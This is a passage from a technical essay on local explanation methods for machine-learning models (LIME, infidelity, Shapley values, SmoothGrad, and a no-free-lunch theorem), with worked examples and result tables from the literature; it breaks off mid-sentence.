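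They call the sign change worrying and recommend large widths. A large width makes the explanation less sensitive to the exact setting because it describes the model's average behaviour over the whole range of the training data. That is a poor answer for a user who asked about one applicant.

Amoukou and Brunel tested LIME's kernel width on German credit data, which describe 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and computed LIME coefficients for the rest at two widths, the median distance between pairs of applicants (a common rule of thumb) and half that distance. Halving the width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

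This is the most direct evidence here that an ordinary choice of width could alter a lending explanation, but the 20% figure probably overstates the effect. Amoukou and Brunel report no comparison between repeated runs at the same width, and sampling noise alone can change the sign of a coefficient close to zero. Noise was clearly visible in another of their tests, where they set a₁ and a₃ to zero in the switching model so that f never used x₁ or x₃. LIME still gave both features non-zero coefficients, although Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature f never uses gets a coefficient of zero apart from sampling noise. Noise may also explain some of the sign changes in the credit data, and the 20% figure does not show how many of the changes involved features important enough to appear in a letter.

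### When a narrow kernel leaves nothing to explain

Gaudel and colleagues found that a narrower kernel made the surrogate less faithful on the wine data set from the public UCI repository, even though a small region should be easier to approximate with a straight line. They explained a random forest's predictions using tabular LIME with binning turned off, so that the surrogate used the chemical measurements themselves. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Widths of 0.75 and 100 both gave non-zero coefficients but put the features in a different order. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

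LIME draws its samples from the same wide distribution whatever the kernel width, so at a width of 0.1 almost all the weight fell on the explained wine itself. A single point can't determine a line's slope, so the regression had almost no information about the slopes. LIME's ridge penalty then pulled them towards zero, which produced the empty result.

Binning can also cause this failure. LIME recodes every input that shares all its bins with x₀ as the same row of ones. If only these inputs have noticeable weight, the surrogate is fitted to identical rows and can only be a constant, as Garreau and von Luxburg point out.

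With unlimited samples and no penalty, the coefficients would not generally vanish as the kernel width shrinks. Even tiny weights determine a slope given enough samples, because only their relative sizes matter. *Looking Deeper* states that all coefficients go to zero as the width does, but this cannot hold for the exact, unpenalised fit, since the paper's own formula for a linear model does not contain the width. The penalty and the use of 1,000 samples per run better explain the vanishing coefficients in its experiments.

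The zeros in the wine example could come from too few useful samples, from the flatness of the random forest, or from both. A forest's output is a step function, flat almost everywhere and changing only at certain thresholds. Its slope at a typical input is zero, so even a method with perfect sampling would report zeros at a small enough width. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge this for their own method, s-LIME, which draws samples at distances comparable to the chosen width instead of reweighting distant ones. As the width shrinks, s-LIME's coefficients approach the gradient for a smooth model and zero for a forest. For forests, they suggest a larger width or a rule-based explanation instead.

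### The two limits for on/off features

For on/off features, the widest and narrowest kernels give two older measures of influence. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S keep their values and the rest are set to their baselines.

**The Banzhaf value** comes from the study of voting power. It is the average change in output from adding feature i, taken over all possible sets of the other features:

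B_i = (1/2^(d−1)) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the 2^(d−1) sets S that do not contain i, and each set counts equally.

**Leave-one-out** starts from the full input and removes only feature i:

L_i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

As the kernel becomes very wide, the weight of every row of switches approaches 1. The fit then becomes unweighted least squares, which gives the Banzhaf values by a theorem of Hammer and Holzman that Lin and colleagues cite. As the kernel becomes very narrow, the weight of rows missing two or more features becomes negligible compared with that of rows missing only one. That leaves the full input and d inputs with a single feature removed. A linear surrogate with an intercept has d + 1 coefficients, so it can fit all of these points exactly, and each feature's coefficient is then its leave-one-out value. Lin and colleagues argue for this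 limit and check it numerically but do not prove it in general. For the straight-line kernel, it follows from the binomial form, in which the chance of keeping a feature rises to 1 as the kernel narrows.

For the loan score z₁·z₂ + 0.7·z₃, the explanation's coefficient for the applicant's credit history is p, the chance of keeping a feature. This coefficient is 0.5 under the Banzhaf value, which corresponds to p = ½, and 1 under leave-one-out, which corresponds to p = 1. Income gets 0.7 either way, so it ranks first under the Banzhaf value and last under leave-one-out.

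LIME's usual settings are much closer to the wide limit. Lin and colleagues compared LIME with both measures for inputs of 10 to 25 features and found it almost indistinguishable from the Banzhaf value at the settings they took to be the defaults for images, text and tables. They assumed a somewhat wider image kernel than the one Garreau and Mardaoui describe, but the conclusion also holds for the narrower kernel. With 20 patches and that kernel, the neighbourhood keeps 54% of the patches on average, compared with 50% for no kernel at all. A default LIME explanation of an image therefore describes roughly what each patch contributes when about half of the others are missing.

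### Why weighting cannot make image samples local

A narrower kernel would give more weight to samples that keep more of the image intact, but it can only reweight the samples that LIME can produce. For ImageNet photographs, Tan and colleagues measured how far these samples lie from the original. They treated each image as a vector of pixel values and found that the distance between a LIME sample and the original was typically about 0.7 times the norm of the original.

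That is expected when half of the patches turn black, because blacking out half of an image removes about half of its squared norm, and the square root of one half is 0.71. The distance also depends on the baseline. Replacing each patch with its own mean colour, as LIME does by default, never moves the image further than replacing it with black, and moves it much less when the patches are smooth.

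LIME either keeps a patch or replaces it completely, so it never samples a slightly changed patch, whatever the kernel width. The changed images closest to the original have one patch replaced, which is why the narrowest kernel leads to leave-one-out and not to the gradient. A user therefore can't learn from LIME how f responds to faint changes in an image.

The samples also lie on only one side of the original. If a pixel is brighter than the baseline, LIME only tests the effect of darkening it. For f(x) = x² at x₀ = 1, the slope is 2, but LIME gives an average slope of 1 with a baseline of 0 and 3 with a baseline of 2, whatever the kernel width.

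Tan and colleagues tried six baselines on real images: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the mean colour of each patch. Even with more than 2,000 samples per explanation, the most important patch was the same under different baselines less than 70% of the time. Sampling noise may account for part of this variation, because their LIME results also varied between random seeds when the kernel was narrow.

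Tan and colleagues also report that LIME at the default width of 0.25 gave coefficients near zero and explained almost none of the model's behaviour. However, they used straight-line distance, whereas the LIME software uses cosine distance. With 20 patches, an image that has lost half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ under straight-line distance and 0.50 under cosine distance. Their findings about distance and one-sidedness are unaffected, because they concern the samples before weighting.

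Tan and colleagues instead add random noise to the image, producing samples centred on the original with a spread that the user chooses. These samples can be as close to the original as the user likes, lie on both sides of it, and need no baseline. However, adding small amounts of noise measures how sensitive the classifier is to slight changes in a patch, whereas replacing the patch measures how much the prediction depends on the patch's content. To find out whether the husky classifier relied on snow, one would want to remove the snow, which produces a sample that is not close to the original photograph.

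## The infidelity measure and its many optimal explanations

LIME leaves the choice of neighbourhood mostly to software defaults. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) makes that choice part of the definition of its measure, infidelity, which scores any feature attribution against a distribution of changes to the input that the user has to specify.

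### What infidelity measures

A perturbation I is a list of numbers, one per feature, that the user subtracts from the explained input. The changed input is therefore x₀ − I. The infidelity of an attribution φ is

INFD(φ) = E[(I·φ − (f(x₀) − f(x₀ − I)))²]

- I·φ is the drop in output that the attribution predicts. It multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results.
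- f(x₀) − f(x₀ − I) is the drop that the model actually produces.
- E averages the squared gap between the two over the perturbation distribution.

Lower is better, and zero means that the attribution predicts every drop in that distribution exactly.

In the loan example, the risk score was z₁·z₂ + 0.7·z₃, and LIME with σ = 1 gave (0.73, 0.73, 0.70) for credit history, debts and income. Switching off the debts lowers the score by 1, but the attribution predicts a drop of 0.73, so the squared gap is 0.07. Switching off both debts and history also lowers the score by 1, but the attribution predicts a drop of 1.46, so the squared gap is 0.21. If the distribution contained only these two changes, with equal probability, the infidelity would be 0.14.

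Infidelity compares changes in output, but it is also the squared loss of a linear surrogate that has to equal f at the explained input x₀. This surrogate predicts f(x₀) − I·φ at each changed input, so its errors are exactly those in the infidelity formula. LIME's loss also compares outputs, but its surrogate has a free intercept and may differ from f at x₀, as it did for the loan applicant.

Forcing the fit through the explained input also changes the coefficients. In the neighbourhood with σ = 1, the best attribution goes from (0.73, 0.73, 0.70) to (0.78, 0.78, 0.75). The income coefficient rises from 0.70 to 0.75 even though switching off income always lowers the score by exactly 0.7. This happens because a linear surrogate can't reproduce the interaction between history and debts, and without a free intercept to absorb the average error, the income coefficient absorbs part of it. The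 constraint makes no difference if f is linear in the features, or if the perturbations of every feature average to zero. Noise centred on the explained input meets the second condition, but removals don't, because they always move a feature in the same direction.

### Solving for the best attribution

Write Δ(I) for the actual drop, f(x₀) − f(x₀ − I). At the minimum, the derivative of the infidelity with respect to φ is zero:

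2·E[I·(Iᵀφ − Δ(I))] = 0

Rearranging gives the normal equations of least squares:

E[IIᵀ]·φ = E[I·Δ(I)]

Here IIᵀ is the square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is I_i·I_j. If its average is invertible, there is exactly one best attribution:

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ · E[I·Δ(I)]

This formula needs only the model's outputs. With a single feature, it reduces to E[I·Δ(I)]/E[I²]. For the cubic x³ − x at zero, this gives E[I⁴]/σ² − 1, the same slope as before.

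Yeh and colleagues write the optimum in terms of gradients. Let IG(I) be the average gradient of f along the straight line from x₀ − I to x₀. This average is the main ingredient of integrated gradients, a method that multiplies it by the change in each feature. The total change along the line equals the average gradient times the step, so Δ(I) = Iᵀ·IG(I), and

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ · E[IIᵀ·IG(I)]

The best attribution is therefore a weighted average of these average gradients, with more weight on larger perturbations. Yeh and colleagues compare it to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The two are identical if the perturbations are Gaussian noise centred on the input. In that case, the constraint on the intercept has no effect, and Han and colleagues' result on slopes applies directly.

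If E[IIᵀ] is not invertible, many attributions tie for the lowest infidelity. In this case, Yeh and colleagues add a small number to the diagonal or use a pseudo-inverse (a substitute for the inverse that always exists). Either step selects one of the tied attributions, but there is no reason to prefer it based on infidelity.

### What each perturbation makes optimal

Suppose the user changes one randomly chosen feature at a time, by a tiny amount ε. Each perturbation then involves only one coefficient, and setting it to Δ/ε exactly matches Δ, the drop in the model's output. As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches the partial derivative, so the best attribution approaches the gradient.

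If the user instead sets one feature at a time to zero, then I_i = x_i, and the best attribution satisfies

φ_i·x_i = f(x₀) − f(x₀ with feature i set to zero)

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out value with a baseline of zero. For images, this is usually called occlusion, because the method covers part of the picture with a grey patch.

The factor x_i matters when people compare attributions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call φ_i a local attribution and φ_i·x_i a global one. "Local" here refers to the units of the attribution, not to how far the changed inputs lie from x₀. In their example, a model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The local attributions, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar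 would earn more in the second investment. The global ones, $105,000 and $10,000, show that most of the capital comes from the first. Infidelity as defined above scores local attributions. To score a global one, the user replaces I with a list of which features changed, as *Captum* (2020) describes for a library of explanation software.

Now suppose there is only one perturbation, a fixed jump from x₀ to a baseline x′. The infidelity is zero whenever

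Σ φ_i·(x_i − x′_i) = f(x₀) − f(x′)

This property, completeness, requires the attributions, in global form, to add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline. Ancona and colleagues note that it is also called "summation to delta" and, in game theory, "efficiency".

One equation can't determine several attributions. The loan applicant's score is 1.7, and it is 0 with every feature switched off. The attributions (0.5, 0.5, 0.7), (1, 0, 0.7), (0, 0, 1.7) and (−5, 0, 6.7) all add up to 1.7, so they all have zero infidelity. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness for smooth models, and some other methods do under certain conditions. Whenever methods satisfy completeness, they all have zero infidelity under this distribution, however much their attributions differ for individual features.

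Ancona and colleagues had proposed a stricter test, sensitivity-n. An attribution passes if, for every set of n features, its global attributions add up to the drop in output when those features are removed together. Occlusion meets this test for n = 1, and when n includes all features, the test is the same as completeness. None of the methods they compared passes for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't represent interactions. They therefore measured the correlation between predicted and actual drops over 100 random sets of each size. Occlusion did best for small sets and steadily worse for larger ones. They also deleted pixels from a handwritten zero in order of importance. The output changed faster at first with occlusion's ranking, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with the ranking from integrated gradients, so the better explanation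 depended on how much of the image was missing. Yeh and colleagues built on this test by using squared error instead of correlation and allowing any perturbation instead of only the removal of n features.

### Why the Shapley value needs an infinite weight

The Shapley value is another measure from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching it on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the features one at a time from the baseline. These values always satisfy completeness.

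Yeh and colleagues state that the Shapley values minimise infidelity if the user removes random sets of features and gives each set of s features, out of d, a probability proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s))

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. However, the denominator is zero for s = 0 and s = d, so the weight is infinite and the formula does not define a probability distribution as it stands. The case s = 0 is harmless, because removing nothing never produces an error. The case s = d, where everything is removed, decides the answer.

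For f = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, each feature has a Shapley value of ½, because whichever feature is switched on second raises the output from 0 to 1. But if the user removes only one feature at a time, the output drops by 1 each time, so the best attribution is (1, 1), which has zero infidelity.

Now add the removal of both features, with w times the weight of each single removal. By symmetry both features get the same attribution, a, which minimises

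2(a − 1)² + w(2a − 1)²

The solution is a = (1 + w)/(1 + 2w). This equals 1 for w = 0, 0.67 for w = 1 and 0.52 for w = 10, and it reaches ½ only in the limit of infinite w. The Shapley values are therefore optimal only if completeness is imposed as a constraint. Covert and Lee (2020) write the problem this way in *Improving KernelSHAP*. The program they study estimates Shapley values by weighted regression, enforcing the two infinite weights as exact conditions and sampling only the sets in between. *shapr* (2025), which describes another package for Shapley values, replaces the infinite weights with a large constant such as 10⁶, which would put a within a millionth of ½ in this example.

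No linear attribution matches all three drops. As in the loan example, (1, 1) overstates the effect of removing both features, while the Shapley values predict a drop of only ½ for removing one feature, when the actual drop is 1.

### Noisy baselines and missing squares

Yeh and colleagues also used infidelity to design two new explanations, by choosing a perturbation first and then solving for the attribution.

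The noisy-baseline explanation replaces the input with a baseline plus Gaussian noise. Completeness depends on one exact baseline, and the noise is meant to reduce that dependence. It also makes E[IIᵀ] invertible, so there is only one optimum. But the changed input, x₀ − I, then retains nothing of the explained input. If the baseline is black, f is run on the same black images with random specks whether the explained image shows a 3 or an 8. As the noise shrinks, the formula for φ* gives the attribution closest to the gradient at the *baseline*, rather than at the explained input, among all those that satisfy completeness.

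The square-removal explanation is based on perturbations that set a randomly placed square of the image to zero. Yeh and colleagues argue that removing scattered pixels destroys little information, since the surrounding pixels still show what was there. Their squares were 1 to 10 pixels wide for handwritten digits and 10 to 30 pixels wide for ImageNet photographs. The size of the removed region can affect the attribution. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches, only the larger patches produced an attribution focused on the main subject.

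The table gives the exact optimum for x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) under seven perturbation distributions, with a baseline of zero.

| Perturbation | Best attribution |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise around the input, any width | (1, 1) |
| Remove one feature at a time | (1, 1) |
| Multiply each feature by a random number between 0 and 1 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Remove each feature with probability ½ | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Shapley weights, with completeness as a constraint | (0.50, 0.50) |
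| Jump to the baseline plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 | (0.33, 0.33) |
| Jump to the baseline | any two numbers that add up to 1 |

For the fourth row, LIME with no kernel would use the same draws but give 0.50, because its intercept is free.

### Scores on images

Yeh and colleagues compared their two explanations with existing ones on image classifiers, averaging over 50 images. They computed each optimum from 20,000 random perturbations and estimated infidelity from 1,000. Before scoring, they multiplied each attribution by the single factor that minimised its infidelity, so that a method would not score worse merely because it used different units. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) gives this factor as E[(I·φ)·Δ(I)]/E[(I·φ)²].

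The table shows their results for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. "Smoothed" means averaged over noisy copies of the image, as in SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. "SHAP" refers to estimated Shapley values.

| Explanation | Infidelity, noisy baseline | Infidelity, square removal |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 |
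| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.13 | 2.38 |
| Guided backpropagation, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| SHAP | not reported | 1.20 |
| Noisy-baseline optimum | 0.51 | not reported |
| Square-removal optimum | not reported | 0.46 |

The square-removal optimum also had the lowest infidelity on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 2.27 against 5.78 for SHAP and about 14 to 16 for the other methods. On ImageNet it scored 0.04 against 0.15 to 0.25 for the others. That comparison left out SHAP, which produced only noise on images of that size.

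Each new explanation wins its column because it is defined to minimise that column's score, so apart from sampling error no other explanation could score lower. Rescaling gave each rival one adjustable number, while the optimal explanation for a digit has 784, one per pixel. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that this result is expected. When they switched to the perturbation that defines SHAP, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. They did not report how either new explanation scored under the other's perturbation, which would have been a harder test.

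The benefit of smoothing is more informative, because nobody fitted the smoothed gradients to these perturbations. Yeh and colleagues illustrate it with an invented function of two inputs whose gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow bands. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that the second input is irrelevant. Yet raising the second input to 15.9 raises the output to 18. They call the gradient unfaithful and prefer the smoothed version, about (0.5, 0.5). But if neither input changes by more than 0.05, the gradient predicts the output exactly and the smoothed version doesn't. The large perturbations in their experiments are probably why smoothing helped. On MNIST, infidelity fell and then rose as they widened the smoothing.

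### Why the scores can't be compared

An infidelity score depends on the perturbation distribution as much as on the explanation. In the MNIST table, the gradient's infidelity falls from 4.12 to 2.38 when only the perturbation changes.

The cubic x³ − x at x₀ = 0 shows how misleading it can be to compare infidelity scores across perturbation distributions. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the best attribution is 2, and its infidelity is 6. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.02, an attribution of zero, which would mean that x has no effect, has an infidelity of about 0.0004. The second score is about 15,000 times lower because small perturbations hardly change the output, so even an attribution of zero produces only small errors. Dividing each score by the average squared drop would put them on a common scale, but they would still measure error over different changes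 to the input.

Infidelity scores also depend on the model. Yeh and colleagues repeated the square-removal test on a digit classifier trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. With the same explanation methods, the gradient's infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36 and the square-removal optimum's from 0.46 to 0.06.

Later papers use the name "infidelity" for quite different tests. *FRInGe* (2026) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, using 50 draws per image. No attribution can have a lower expected score under that distribution than SmoothGrad with the same noise. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) multiplies every feature by a random number between 0 and 1, which removes half of each feature on average. Scores from the two papers are not comparable because the perturbations differ.

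Some researchers treat the distribution as part of the measure. Gevaert and colleagues report separate results for the noisy-baseline and square-removal variants of infidelity. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) notes that any perturbation distribution biases the evaluation and presents its faithfulness scores as valid only under its own protocol.

### A test with people

Yeh and colleagues' definition calls for "meaningful perturbations of interest", and they tested whether an explanation optimised for such perturbations helps people understand a model. This test is better evidence for their approach than the scores on images.

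They made images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, then trained one classifier that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption. To train the second, they replaced the animal with one from another class in 60% of the training images, so that the caption was the more reliable clue. Sixteen people then saw images with explanations and said which half the model was using. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of the two models and four explanations, which gave 32 answers per explanation.

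| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Optimal explanation | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the three existing explanations did not help, while the optimal one clearly did. This is a real advantage that the definition of infidelity does not guarantee. The table is weaker evidence that infidelity predicts usefulness in general, because although accuracy rises as infidelity falls, the first three explanations are only one correct answer apart (15, 16 and 17 out of 32).

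The perturbation also gave the optimal explanation a large advantage. It removed either the left or the right half of the image, because Yeh and colleagues knew that the caption always filled one half. With only two perturbations and a separate number for every pixel, an attribution can match both drops in output exactly, so the infidelity is zero. The numbers in each half add up to the drop when that half is removed, which is almost exactly what the participants had to work out. The study therefore supports choosing a perturbation that matches the user's question, but it doesn't show that noisy baselines or random squares would have worked as well. For images where the caption could be anywhere, Yeh and colleagues suggest using a program that detects captions, though someone would still have to suspect the caption first.

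## Eight methods as one approximation problem, and the no-free-lunch theorem

Under the infidelity measure, the gradient, leave-one-out values and SmoothGrad are each the best attribution for some perturbation distribution. Han and colleagues similarly describe eight published methods, including LIME, as fitting a simple model g to the black-box model f around x₀. In their account, the methods differ only in which perturbed inputs they use and how they measure the error.

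### The framework and its eight cases

Han and colleagues call their framework local function approximation. The user chooses a class G of simple models, a distribution for a random quantity ξ (the noise), an operation that combines ξ with x₀ to give a changed input x_ξ, and a loss ℓ. The explanation is

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where E averages over the noise. The operation is either addition, which gives x₀ + ξ, or multiplication, where ξ = 0 removes a feature and ξ = 1 keeps it. The loss has to meet one condition: its average must be zero exactly when f and g agree on every changed input that the noise can produce. If f itself belongs to G and the noise covers the whole input space, the best g is therefore f.

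The table lists the eight methods. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) introduced C-LIME, a simplified LIME for numerical features. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by weighted regression. Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by its feature's value. The surrogate is always linear, and removed features are set to zero. The last column gives each method's result for the cubic x³ − x at x = 2, with σ = 1 for C-LIME and SmoothGrad.

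| Method | Changed inputs | Loss | Attribution for the cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | squared error | 14 |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise | gradient matching | 14 |
| Gradient | x₀ plus Gaussian noise, as σ shrinks to 0 | gradient matching | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | x₀ times a random number between 0 and 1 | gradient matching | 6 |
| Gradient × input | x₀ times a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | gradient matching | 22 |
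| LIME | random features removed, weighted by LIME's kernel | squared error | 6 |
| KernelSHAP | random features removed, with Shapley weights | squared error | 6 |
| Occlusion | one random feature removed | squared error | 6 |

All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different properties of the cubic. Its slope at x = 2 is 11, and its average slope over the Gaussian neighbourhood is 14. The slope times x is 22, and the output rises by 6 between x = 0 and x = 2. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion agree here only because the cubic has a single feature and therefore no interactions. For the applicant's credit history in the loan score, LIME gives 0.73 (at σ = 1), KernelSHAP gives 0.50 and occlusion gives 1.

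Some rows fit the framework only loosely. Han and colleagues use a linear model without an intercept, although LIME's software fits an intercept. For occlusion, they compare g with the drop in f's output rather than with the output itself. They also note that, as far as they know, no LIME implementation tests g on perturbed inputs held out from the fit, so g may overfit a small sample.

The framework does not cover guided backpropagation and several related methods. These methods change the rules for passing signals back through a network, so they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. A method that approximates only the function could not treat the two networks differently. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still uses the framework, presenting the same eight methods in the same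 form.

### Gradient matching

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares how fast those outputs change as the noise changes:

ℓ = ‖∇f(x_ξ) − ∇g‖²

Both gradients are with respect to ξ. Functions with the same gradient everywhere can differ by a constant, so this loss determines the slopes of g but not its intercept.

If g is linear with weights w, its gradient is w everywhere, and the task is to minimise E[‖∇f(x_ξ) − w‖²]. The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so

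w = E[∇f(x_ξ)]

When the noise ξ is added to the input, changing ξ changes the input by the same amount, so the weights are the average gradient over noisy copies of x₀, which is SmoothGrad. This holds exactly for any finite sample, and as σ shrinks the average approaches the gradient at x₀.

With multiplied noise, the chain rule brings in a factor of x_i:

w_i = x_i · E[∂f/∂x_i at the input ξ·x₀]

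If ξ is uniform between 0 and 1, the perturbed inputs are spread evenly along the straight line from zero to x₀, and the formula gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. If ξ stays close to 1, only the gradient at x₀ matters and the result is gradient × input.

For integrated gradients, the loss does not quite meet the framework's condition. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the functions x₁ and x₂ have identical outputs, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the loss is not zero. The attribution therefore depends on how f behaves just off the line as well as on it. Equal outputs imply equal gradients only if the noise varies in every direction. Drawing a separate random number for each feature would achieve that, but the result would no longer be integrated gradients.

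### Two methods with the same neighbourhood

Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation if both use the same Gaussian noise, even though SmoothGrad averages gradients and C-LIME only fits a linear function to the model's outputs. C-LIME draws samples from a Gaussian centred on x₀ and weights them equally. Unlike LIME, it has no bins, kernel, penalty or limit on the number of features.

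The proof rests on Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables that takes only a few lines with one feature. Let a be a noisy input with mean x₀ and variance σ², and let φ be its density. For a Gaussian,

φ′(a) = −(a − x₀)·φ(a)/σ²

SmoothGrad is the average derivative, E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a)φ(a) da. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to φ. The boundary terms vanish because the Gaussian density falls off so fast, which leaves

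E[f′(a)] = −∫ f(a)φ′(a) da = (1/σ²) ∫ (a − x₀)·f(a)·φ(a) da = cov(a, f(a))/σ²

The right-hand side is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input. This is the least-squares slope, so it is also C-LIME's coefficient. With several features, both methods give Σ⁻¹cov(a, f(a)), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this on small neural networks trained on simulated data, Polish companies' finances and online shopping sessions. The SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations grew closer as the number of samples increased, and were nearly equal after about 100 samples. If the two methods give different explanations when run with different widths, the disagreement may come entirely from the widths.

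The equality has three limits.

- **The noise must be Gaussian.** With uniform noise, as the cubic has already shown, matching gradients and matching outputs can give slopes of opposite sign.
- **The model must not jump.** Suppose f is 0 below zero and 1 above it, and x₀ = 0. The derivative is zero wherever it exists, so SmoothGrad returns 0, but at σ = 1 the least-squares slope is 0.40. The theorem as stated requires only that the derivative exist almost everywhere, which would wrongly include this case. The exception matters because random forests are made of such steps.
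- **The fit must have no penalty.** A ridge penalty of strength λ multiplies C-LIME's coefficients by σ²/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, this halves them at σ = 0.1 but lowers them by only 1% at σ = 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, after results in learning theory and optimisation. It uses the following quantities.

- ℓ(x) is the loss of a given g at a single input x, for example the squared gap between f(x) and g(x).
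- d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case loss that any g in G can achieve over the whole input space. To find it, take the largest loss of each g over all inputs, then pick the g for which this is smallest.
- g* is an explanation fitted on a neighbourhood Z₁, and its loss is at most ε at every input in Z₁.

**Theorem.** For any such g*, there is another neighbourhood Z₂ around x₀ that contains an input where the loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

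The proof has three steps.

1. Search the whole input space for the input where g* has its largest loss, and call it x_adv.
2. Let Z₂ be the uniform distribution on the straight line from x₀ to x_adv. The largest loss in Z₂ is then the loss at x_adv.
3. Since g* belongs to G, its largest loss over all inputs cannot be smaller than the best worst-case loss in G, which is d(f, G).

For the cubic f = x³ − x with inputs between −2 and 2, the line with the smallest worst-case error is g = 2x. It misses by 2 at x = −2, −1, 1 and 2, so d(f, G) is 4 under squared error. The line fitted at x₀ = 0 with σ = 0.1 has a slope of −0.97 and misses by 7.94 at x = 2, a squared error of 63. The neighbourhood Z₂ could be the range from 0 to 2.

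### What the theorem leaves open

The proof doesn't require x_adv to be close to x₀. If x₀ is the loan applicant, x_adv might be someone with no income, no debts and a 90-year credit history. The theorem also doesn't show that the badly fitted input could occur in reality, or that anyone would want to know about it.

The proof also does not use the bound ε, so the theorem holds equally for a g chosen at random. The bound is needed only to show that the neighbourhoods differ. If ε is below d(f, G), Z₂ must contain an input that Z₁ does not.

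A single bad input also has little effect on most explanations, because the methods in the table minimise an average. Suppose g* matches f exactly in 999 of every 1,000 draws from Z₂ and is off by 1 in the other. Its largest squared error is 1, but its average squared error is 0.001, and few people would call it unfaithful over Z₂.

Li (2026) proves a related result about averages in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. Suppose the average losses of an explanation and the true model differ by no more than ε₀, but in some region the explanation's average loss is higher by at least δ. If a share λ of the probability moves into that region, the explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε₀. With δ = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.04. This result is more relevant to practice than one about a single bad point, and the shift it requires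 can be small. However, Li has to assume that there is a region where the explanation is systematically wrong, which is most of what a critic would want to establish.

An explanation can also be faithful on average but wrong "precisely where the user reads it", as Koriche and colleagues warn. Someone given the explanation "short credit history, heavy debts" will probably apply it to other people with both problems. If such people are a small part of the neighbourhood, the explanation can be wrong about them and still have a low average error.

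The theorem also doesn't show that the attribution would change with the neighbourhood. For x² at x₀ = 1, a line fitted over any neighbourhood symmetric about x₀ has the same slope. If inputs range from −1 to 3, a line fitted very close to x₀ misses by 4 at x = 3, but refitting it to the whole range changes only the intercept.

Finally, the theorem is trivial when f belongs to G, because d(f, G) is then zero and the theorem guarantees only that some loss is at least zero. If f is nearly linear, d(f, G) is small and the guarantee is weak.

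Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. This is generally right for nonlinear models, but the better support comes from examples and experiments with neighbourhoods that people might choose. The cubic's attribution changes sign between two ordinary widths, and halving LIME's kernel width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients in Amoukou and Brunel's credit data. Tan and colleagues explained image classifications using Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise with the same standard deviation (Laplace noise produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise). They then measured the fit at various distances from the image, and different kinds of noise did best at different distances. In Han and colleagues' own perturbation tests, different methods also did best under different perturbations.

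Disagreement between methods is weaker evidence. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Different neighbourhoods and different units probably each explain part of this. A method that returns slopes and one that returns slopes multiplied by the input can rank features differently even when f is linear and the neighbourhood is irrelevant.

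### Model recovery

Han and colleagues propose choosing among the eight methods with a rule called model recovery, which they describe as a sanity check. If f belongs to the class of simple models, a method should be able to return f itself under at least one noise distribution of the type it uses.

For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, the gradient is w everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which all add noise, therefore return w. If the noise instead multiplies the features, then

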